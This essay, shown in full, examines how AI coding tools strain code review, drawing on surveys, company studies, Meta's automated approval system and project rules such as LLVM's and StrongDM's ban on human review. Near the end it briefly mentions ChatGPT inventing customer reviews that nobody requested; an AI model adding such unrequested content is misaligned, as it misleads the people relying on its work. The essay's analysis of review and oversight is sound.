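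Yet respondents who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up, although the correlation was weak (0.16). This is most likely because reviewers who are already busy turn to AI. One interviewee wrote his own review agent when he realised he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone.

The people who said AI had improved their reviews were also a different group from those who said they were struggling, though both groups came from the same workforce. Newman and colleagues randomly assigned most respondents to questions either about using AI for review or about their workload. AI may well save time on each review while the number and size of the reviews grow faster.

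Some of the saved time also goes into checking the tool. 54% of respondents found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. 35% found the comments inaccurate or incomplete that often, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify that often. One interviewee avoided running AI review on colleagues' changes because he would then be responsible for verifying everything it raised. Another warned that people sometimes introduced new problems by acting on comments that sounded reasonable but were wrong.

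Reviewers can believe that AI improved a review without having found more faults. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who began with ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted issues than those who worked alone. Today's tools are better, but the survey did not check anyone's reviews against known faults. Of its respondents, 46% worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

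### What reviewers rate as helpful

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. Among practices involving AI review, respondents most favoured having authors run it on their own changes before asking a colleague to review them. A statistical model of the rankings gave this practice a 29% chance of coming first. Running several passes or several AI reviewers had a 20% chance, while written instructions on what the team expects and access to more of the relevant code had 11% each.

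A separate question covered changes to the way teams and organisations work. These are eight of the 14 options.

| Practice | Used it or seen it used | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
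| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Explain how the change was made and how well the author understands it | 18% | 10% |
| Offer review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The last column is biased towards common practices, since respondents were unlikely to recommend something they had never encountered. Dividing it by the previous column gives a rough idea of how people rated a practice they had encountered. By that measure, about 70% of those who had seen authors explain their intent put it in their top two, compared with about two-thirds for the author's own review and a little over a third for requiring readiness. Training rates highest, at about four-fifths, but fewer than 80 people had experienced it.

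The survey's wording doesn't distinguish between authors who reviewed their own change "manually" and those who used an AI tool, though either met the expectation. An author who sends the tool's comments straight to her coding agent can submit a much cleaner change without having read any of it. The agent might fix the formatting and handle an empty value correctly but miss that the discount still skips level 2, because only the author knew the rule. Her colleague would have fewer tedious comments to write, but he would still have to find that mistake.

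One engineering manager asked for both kinds of check. His team had built a review agent, and he expected everyone to run it before opening a pull request. He then asked an AI tool the same questions to see whether they had. He also asked authors to explain the design and the reasons for it in a short plan with each change. The plan could expose the discount mistake if it included the levels, although an author could generate the plan with AI too.

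Reviewers coped partly by reading less. Compared with before, 57% were more selective about what they looked at within a change, 41% decided at the start whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it, and 38% left more minor issues unmentioned. Only 34% set aside more time. Selective review works well if reviewers can tell which parts are risky, but that is difficult when faulty code looks correct.

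Newman and colleagues acknowledge that a practice reviewers call helpful may not be effective. Reviewers naturally like practices that move work back to authors. This is reasonable because authors are usually better placed to do the work, but nobody has yet shown how many more faults these practices would catch.

### A company with orders to double its output

The second company sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It has several hundred engineers, and the researchers keep its name confidential. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

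*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before the order | April 2026, or the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in a typical (median) pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
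| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output hardly changed when the order arrived. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more, and the company reached its target only in the tenth month. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimate that AI raised a typical user's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for everyone at once, and the researchers can't tell from the records how much of it was also due to AI.

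The median pull request grew, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The researchers take this as evidence that developers were not simply gaming the count to meet the target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They accept that it doesn't show how useful the added code was.

The company automated much of its reviewing before most of the additional code arrived. Within months of the order, AI review covered more pull requests than human review did. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose most steeply after November 2025, and by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests had that label.

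Before the number of pull requests began to climb, nine out of ten merged pull requests that received a written human comment went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. It fell because fewer changes went through the slow wait for a human comment, so the drop does not show that the reviewers had caught up.

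### Who reviewed the additional changes

The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, partly because there were more developers. There were 1.5 times as many people reviewing, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The changes were also longer, so each reviewer had about 2.4 times as many changed lines.

Percentages alone are slightly misleading about how reviewers responded, so the next table applies the shares above to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 or so that replaced them. The results are rough because the published shares are approximate and may not start in exactly the same months.

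| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one review comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with a comment had almost halved. The amount of commenting per reviewer barely changed, which matches the records, where the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout. But of the 210 additional pull requests in this example, people commented on only 26, approved 96 without comment, and did not review the other 88.

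A silent approval is evidence only that a review took place. The reviewer may have read every line and left no comments because an AI tool had already dealt with the smaller problems. Half of the pull requests had also received silent approvals before the order. But reviewers were now approving twice as many changes, and longer ones, so they probably didn't read each one as closely as before.

Human review fell for all code, including the remaining handwritten code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely as the others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merge or closure, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

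### Whether other companies saw the same

One company with an unusual target and unlimited AI tools is a poor basis for predictions about others. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied several hundred firms that use Jellyfish, a service for analysing engineering work. They used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare firms before and after adoption. The August version of their paper concludes that coding agents create a bottleneck at code review. Reviews take longer and contain more comments, and more changes need revision.

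*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers opened 35.7% more pull requests. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Completed tasks in the firms' planning software rose by only 13.7%, barely distinguishable from chance.

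Comments per change increased at the 655 firms, whereas the share of pull requests with a human comment almost halved at the company with the doubling target. People at the 655 firms still did most of the reviewing, even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to the large volume of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

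The difference may be partly explained by how much the number of pull requests grew. A team may be able to handle a third more pull requests by spending more time on review. Chen and Stratton estimate, according to Woodruff, that review work grew by 43.4% while coding work shrank by 22.7%. Three times as many pull requests would require a far larger increase in review work. The firms may also be unusually disciplined, since they pay for a service that monitors their engineering.

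Woodruff goes too far in treating the longer review times as proof that reviewers were "reading harder". A review can take longer because the reviewer has ten others open or because the author is slow to reply. The extra comments are better evidence of attention, especially since more changes also needed revision, but they still only measure activity, and some may be only about style.

Hiring more reviewers might not help quickly. In 82.8% of the reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and earlier work at Microsoft found that reviewers give more useful comments on code they have reviewed before. A new reviewer needs time to become that familiar with the code, and may never do so if the people who submit it can't explain it.

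*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds the same pattern at a larger scale. AI brings large gains in writing code, but they shrink at the later stages that depend on people. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise. This is consistent with a review bottleneck, although review is only one of several human steps between writing code and its use.

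### What Meta did about its backlog

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the average size of a merged change by a human author grew by 105.9% over one year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51% (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). If the two figures can be multiplied, each developer produced about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents.

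Over the same year, the share of changes that reviewers handled within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Meta responded by automating part of its code review. Its system, RADAR, first checks who or what produced a change and whether it touches excluded code. A machine-learning model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. A language model also examines what the code does, and must classify every part of the change as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change passes the remaining automatic checks, RADAR can merge it without a human reviewer.

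The risk limit determines how much work this saves. Adams and colleagues report that Meta raised its limit from the 25th percentile, which admits only the safest quarter of changes, to the 50th, which admits the safer half. They report that RADAR now approves about 60% of the changes it reviews. In total, it has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

This can be reasonable, because a reviewer who no longer has to approve the removal of unused code has more time for the payment system. But companies will be tempted to keep raising the limit. Woodruff reports a projection by Chen and Stratton that software output would grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Such a long projection is very uncertain, but it gives executives who believe it a strong reason to want faster approvals. Approval times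 alone don't show whether a team is faster because it has made changes easier to read or because it has stopped reading them.

### Whether more faults got through

Newman and colleagues did not measure defects, but some interviewees thought they were seeing more "little regressions", meaning things that had stopped working. The other three studies counted signs of trouble after the merge, and none found a general increase.

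At the company that doubled its output, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests in the same analysis. A low revert rate suggests there are few failures that people notice quickly and can undo. It would not reflect a missing discount if customers at level 2 never realised they should have had it.

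The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-labelled changes. In the week after such a change was merged, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after the merge of a change without the label. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers may have just been busier. The difference between the two increases is well within the range of chance.

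This test is too crude to rule out a modest increase in faults. For 45.5% of merged pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated. The test didn't count fixes by colleagues. Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, faster than any other kind of work. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't say whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

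According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after the 655 firms adopted agents. He takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional faults, and the higher number of comments and revisions supports this reading. But the same result would appear if the generated code contained no more faults than before, or if users had not yet run into the new ones. Counting bug reports also gives a trivial misalignment the same weight as a lost payment.

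At Meta, changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR accepts only changes that Meta already expects to be safe, so these changes should cause fewer incidents no matter who reviews them.

Adams and colleagues give an example that shows how large this effect can be. Their risk model might flag 10% of changes and thereby catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause the remaining 40%. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any difference in how people or tools reviewed them. (The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change "by over 330%". No reduction can exceed 100%, so this presumably means that other changes took more than four times as long.)

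A company could get better evidence without slowing down much by having people who know the code review a random sample of the changes that qualify for automatic approval. It could then use the number of faults they find to estimate how many are in the changes nobody reads, although the estimate would leave out faults the reviewers missed.

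## Rules on who must check generated work

Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide whether a person has to review each change. Most teams use a written rule instead, and these rules differ on who is responsible for checking the code. The open-source project LLVM makes the author responsible, while StrongDM, a software company, tells its coding agents that people must not review the code. Most of these rules are recent, and there is very little evidence on whether any of them reduces errors.

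### LLVM: authors must read their own submissions

LLVM makes tools for building compilers. Its policy lets contributors use any AI tool, but they "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking other members to review it. They must also be able to answer questions about their work and be confident that reviewing it is a good use of time for the maintainers, who look after the project and decide what goes into it. The policy covers bug reports, design proposals and review comments as well as code.

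LLVM requires contributors to label work that contains a substantial amount of generated content, and strongly recommends that they write the pull request description themselves. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, and AI reviewers may not post comments that nobody has checked. Contributors may not use AI on the simple problems that LLVM sets aside for beginners, because these exist mainly to help people learn.

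LLVM argues that AI-generated patches can waste maintainers' time. Before AI tools, maintainers were often willing to review any patch, because posting one showed that somebody was interested in the project and might stay for years. Now a person can generate a patch in minutes and never return, so a patch is no longer good evidence of interest, but it takes just as long to review. LLVM calls a submission "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the submission is worth to the project.

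Suppose ten people each submit a generated patch without reading it, each review takes an hour, and only one patch is worth merging. The maintainers spend ten hours to get one useful patch. If each submitter first spent half an hour reading their patch, and six saw that theirs was no good and dropped it, the maintainers would spend four hours. The submitters would spend five hours in total, so the combined time would fall only from ten hours to nine. But the people who wanted the patches merged would do more of the work, which helps because the project is short of maintainers' time, not submitters' time.

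Maintainers don't have to prove that someone used AI. If they judge that a submission breaks the policy, they paste in a standard reply to ask the author why it is valuable enough to review. They can also label it "extractive" so that colleagues give it less priority, and moderators can lock the discussion if the author doesn't improve the submission. Authors can strengthen their case with evidence, such as a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour.

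According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project saw more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. It's FOSS reports that the first draft of the policy limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. A later draft replaced vague wording about "owning the contribution" with explicit duties to review it and answer questions. The final rule appears in LLVM's 23.1.0 documentation.

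LLVM gives no count of nuisance contributions before or after the change, so the policy's effect is unknown. Maintainers also can't tell whether an author has read the code. They can ask about it, but the author can paste the question into a chatbot, which LLVM discourages because it "doesn't help anyone grow". An author who does read the code may still miss a fault, as most participants did in the studies of people checking their own generated code.

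### Bans, disclosure and "double-check everything"

Some projects had rules much earlier. Xiao and colleagues found policies or advice on AI in 12 projects in their February 2024 sample. The table shows eight of them.

| Project | Rule or advice | Reason given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| jqwik | Contributors must have written 100% of their contribution | Unsettled copyright |
| Shoelace | No generated code, even if the contributor has altered it | Ethics and licensing of the training data |
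| mal4j | No generated code | None quoted |
| acme4j | Contributors confirm that they used no AI code generator | None quoted |
| Turms | Discourages ChatGPT's answers in discussions | Lack of critical thinking and responsibility |
| Daffodil | Contributors must disclose generated code in the pull request | None quoted |
| Avalonia | Suggests ChatGPT for descriptions if English isn't the author's first language | A poor description delays review |
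| openai-java | "Double-check everything" | ChatGPT "always makes mistakes" |

A duty to check generated code would not satisfy jqwik or Shoelace, the two projects that give reasons for their bans, because their concerns are not about faulty code. Even a reviewer who reads every line carefully can't tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's copyrighted work. The owner of jqwik told Xiao and colleagues that the ban was an "ethical decision". Among the survey's other respondents, one shared the concerns behind Shoelace's ban, while another thought the ban would stifle productivity.

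Bans are also hard to enforce. Shoelace's maintainer acknowledges this and asks contributors to respect the rule. Turms suggests software for detecting ChatGPT's writing, but two respondents warned that such detectors often wrongly flag text that people wrote themselves.

A duty to disclose is easier to follow, but it doesn't require anyone to check the code. Three respondents supported Daffodil's rule, though one thought disclosure should depend on whether AI had supplied the key idea.

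The advice in openai-java is the most useful to a reviewer because it names a likely fault. The maintainer usually has ChatGPT write simple Java classes from OpenAI's documentation, and warns that it makes mistakes, especially in the annotations that match a field to its name in the data. The code can compile with a wrong name in an annotation, so the reviewer has to compare the names with the documentation. Similarly, the shop's reviewer could be told to compare the discount condition with the rule for levels 2 to 4.

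These texts are nearly three years old, and the projects may have changed them since.

### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on Amazon's response to several outages of its shopping site. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

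| Question | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What part did AI play in the outages? | A briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes" | One incident involved an AI tool; none involved AI-written code |
| Do AI-assisted changes need senior approval? | Yes, if the engineer is junior or mid-level | No |
| Was the meeting about the outages unusual? | Amazon used it for a "deep dive" into what had gone wrong | It was a routine weekly meeting |

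Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes one of the outages at Amazon, which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. She also cites a Financial Times report that someone deleted the briefing's reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to play down the role of AI, or someone may have noticed a mistake in the draft.

Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting one engineer's error spread so far. That description is narrow, since the error began with an AI tool's advice. The case also shows how a rule about AI-assisted changes could fail, because the senior engineer would have to know both that the advice came from AI and that the wiki was out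 of date.

The reports and the denial may both be partly right, because Amazon could have tightened its rules for everyone. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, internal documents describe a 90-day reset that required additional approvals and more documentation for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says two reviews were required. If the rule covered all changes to the ordering system, Amazon could truthfully deny having introduced a rule about AI, even if AI-assisted changes were one reason for it.

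Amazon did confirm a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. It said it had introduced the rule after an earlier outage of a tool that customers of its cloud business, AWS, use to track costs. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer. It was also unclear whether the rule applied to AI agents.

The reports date from the beginning of the reset, so they contain no evidence of its effect. One advantage of senior approval is that reviewers who know the code tend to give more useful comments. But if one senior engineer approves the work of six colleagues who each submit 20 changes a month, that is 120 reviews a month, or about six every working day, and about 12 a day if AI doubles the colleagues' output.

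### A human reviewer for every change

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, require a human to review every pull request, both for security and so that a person is responsible. The owner of WrongSecrets, an OWASP project, told Xiao and colleagues that everything in a pull request gets rigorous review anyway.

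A requirement of this kind is simple, and a team can enforce it by setting its software to block any merge without an approval. Its effect depends on who counts as the reviewer. If the developer who gave an agent its task may also approve the result, no second person has to review it. Even if someone else has to approve, that person can comply by approving without comment, as was common at the company that doubled its output.

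Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, similarly advises customers who add AI review to also require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for the part of the program being changed. Anthropic's own Claude Code team follows a looser rule.

### The Claude Code team: people approve the risky changes

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Osmani, Lunt and Wang explain that machines now do most of the team's code reading. They think that whether a person read the code is a poor measure of safety, and prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. The team wants to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents do not increase.

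A change goes through these steps:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the earlier work, reviews the changed lines.
2. On the pull request, automated tests run on several operating systems, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that survive by severity. A separate AI review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
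4. An automatic classifier reads the change and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the program with the change applied.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do. The team can switch a faulty feature off or undo the change.

The fourth step differs most from the rules at OWASP and Debian. It would work well for a change to how the shop stores passwords, which any good classifier should send to a person. The discount condition is harder because "greater than 2" looks like routine code. It would reach a human reviewer only if the classifier flagged pricing as risky or the team had put that part of the program on the list.

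Interface text could easily end up in the group that nobody has to approve. The first step offers some protection, since Osmani and colleagues describe giving Claude a screenshot to compare with the design, which would show the "Cancel" button under the question "Cancel this order?"

Anthropic appears to have relaxed its approach during 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) described approval as a decision for people. In July, people still reviewed critical changes, but the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers", according to Willison, a programmer who interviewed team members. According to the October account, some changes can merge without a person's approval.

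### What Anthropic's figures show

According to Osmani and colleagues, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are the only results reported for any of the rules described here, and they come from a company that sells both the coding agent and an AI review service.

The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5%, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. This matters by the team's own standard, because Osmani and colleagues count the time people spend fixing bad code as part of the effort of review.

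The team can also deal with a fault without a revert, for example by turning off the faulty feature with a switch. If it doesn't count that as a revert, the figure leaves out some failures. Over the same months, the models may have improved, or the team may have made more small changes that rarely go wrong. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the review process.

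paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls the process good but objects that Claude does all the AI reviewing. In the blogger's own logs, a second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is one developer's count, and the developer may have asked for a second review mainly when a change looked doubtful. Still, the objection fits the experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which two of Anthropic's models accepted many of the same wrong patches.

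Several layers of checking can also fail together for other reasons. Tenki, which has its own products to sell, quotes Anthropic's report on a caching bug in Claude Code that passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of test, and use by employees. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic had hidden the symptoms, so internal use and human review gave less protection than they seemed to.

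### StrongDM: no human review of code

StrongDM makes software that controls access to companies' computer systems. Newman and colleagues quote one of the company's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They describe StrongDM and OpenAI as building "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

Banning human review is easier to defend than it first sounds, because reviewers in the experiments missed about half of the ordinary faults and their time limits how much a company can release. A team might catch more faults by spending those hours on better tests. A ban may also work better than optional review, because the team can't count on a colleague to notice problems and has to find them by running the software and checking what it does.

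Somebody still has to decide what the software should do. A test with a level 2 customer would expose the discount fault immediately if someone who knew the rule had asked for one. Newman and colleagues mention critics who question the quality of the code such factories have made public, but report no figures on faults.

They also cite researchers who draw the opposite conclusion from poor reviewing and want tools that force reviewers to think critically. Such tools might counter the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspect.

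### What Houck and Laycock disagree about

Besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the code through a team, as Osmani and colleagues acknowledge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. Whether this matters is one of the main questions in a dispute between Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developers' productivity, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks.

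In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) argues that code review also helps junior engineers learn from experienced ones and teams share responsibility for their code. He says companies are about to automate review on the assumption that its purpose is to find defects, and that full automation would make sense if this were its only purpose. A company that removes human review may see no rise in defects and discover years later that nobody understands the program. Houck notes that the team behind RADAR recognises this risk, and he wants AI to do the routine work so that people can concentrate on the changes that need judgement.

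Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, shares the worry about understanding but thinks review comes too late to help much. By the time a colleague sees the pull request, the author has chosen a design and built it. If the team wants to compare solutions, it should do so before anyone implements one. A junior engineer learns more from working beside an experienced one than from reading the finished code. Teams can turn important design rules into automated checks and keep human review for exceptions, such as a sensitive security boundary or a change that someone says they're not confident about.

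Laycock also responds to Houck's fear that nobody will understand the code. She doesn't think compulsory pull requests protect against this very well, because engineers need to understand systems, "not diffs" (the lists of changed lines that reviewers read). Half of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed found review less valuable for learning new ways to code than it was before AI, which gives her view some support.

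Houck's earlier article gives a reason to doubt Laycock's advice. He cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed. Working in pairs and holding design sessions take far more discipline than writing a description, so a team that dropped routine review on Laycock's advice might end up with neither review nor its replacements.

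That risk looks real at the company Newman and colleagues studied. In their survey, 44% of respondents said that authors discussed design with them in advance less than before AI, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives 56% and 15%, but those figures are for another question.) One interviewee's team had compromised by reviewing the design and the code in the same pull request, and he was trying to persuade his colleagues that the design document mattered more.

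Houck and Laycock both want people to review high-risk changes and machines to handle routine checks. Houck even praises RADAR, although he also reports that developers don't want AI to merge code by itself. The two differ mainly over the many ordinary changes in between. Laycock would usually let these through without a colleague's review if the team had worked on them together.

Laycock's approach is probably better for the member discount. If the developer and a colleague had written down the levels and agreed on a test for each, they would have caught the mistake before anyone had to look for it in finished code. The shoe shop is a harder case for her. ChatGPT invented customer reviews that nobody had asked for, so nobody would have discussed them in a design session, and someone has to look at the finished page to find them.
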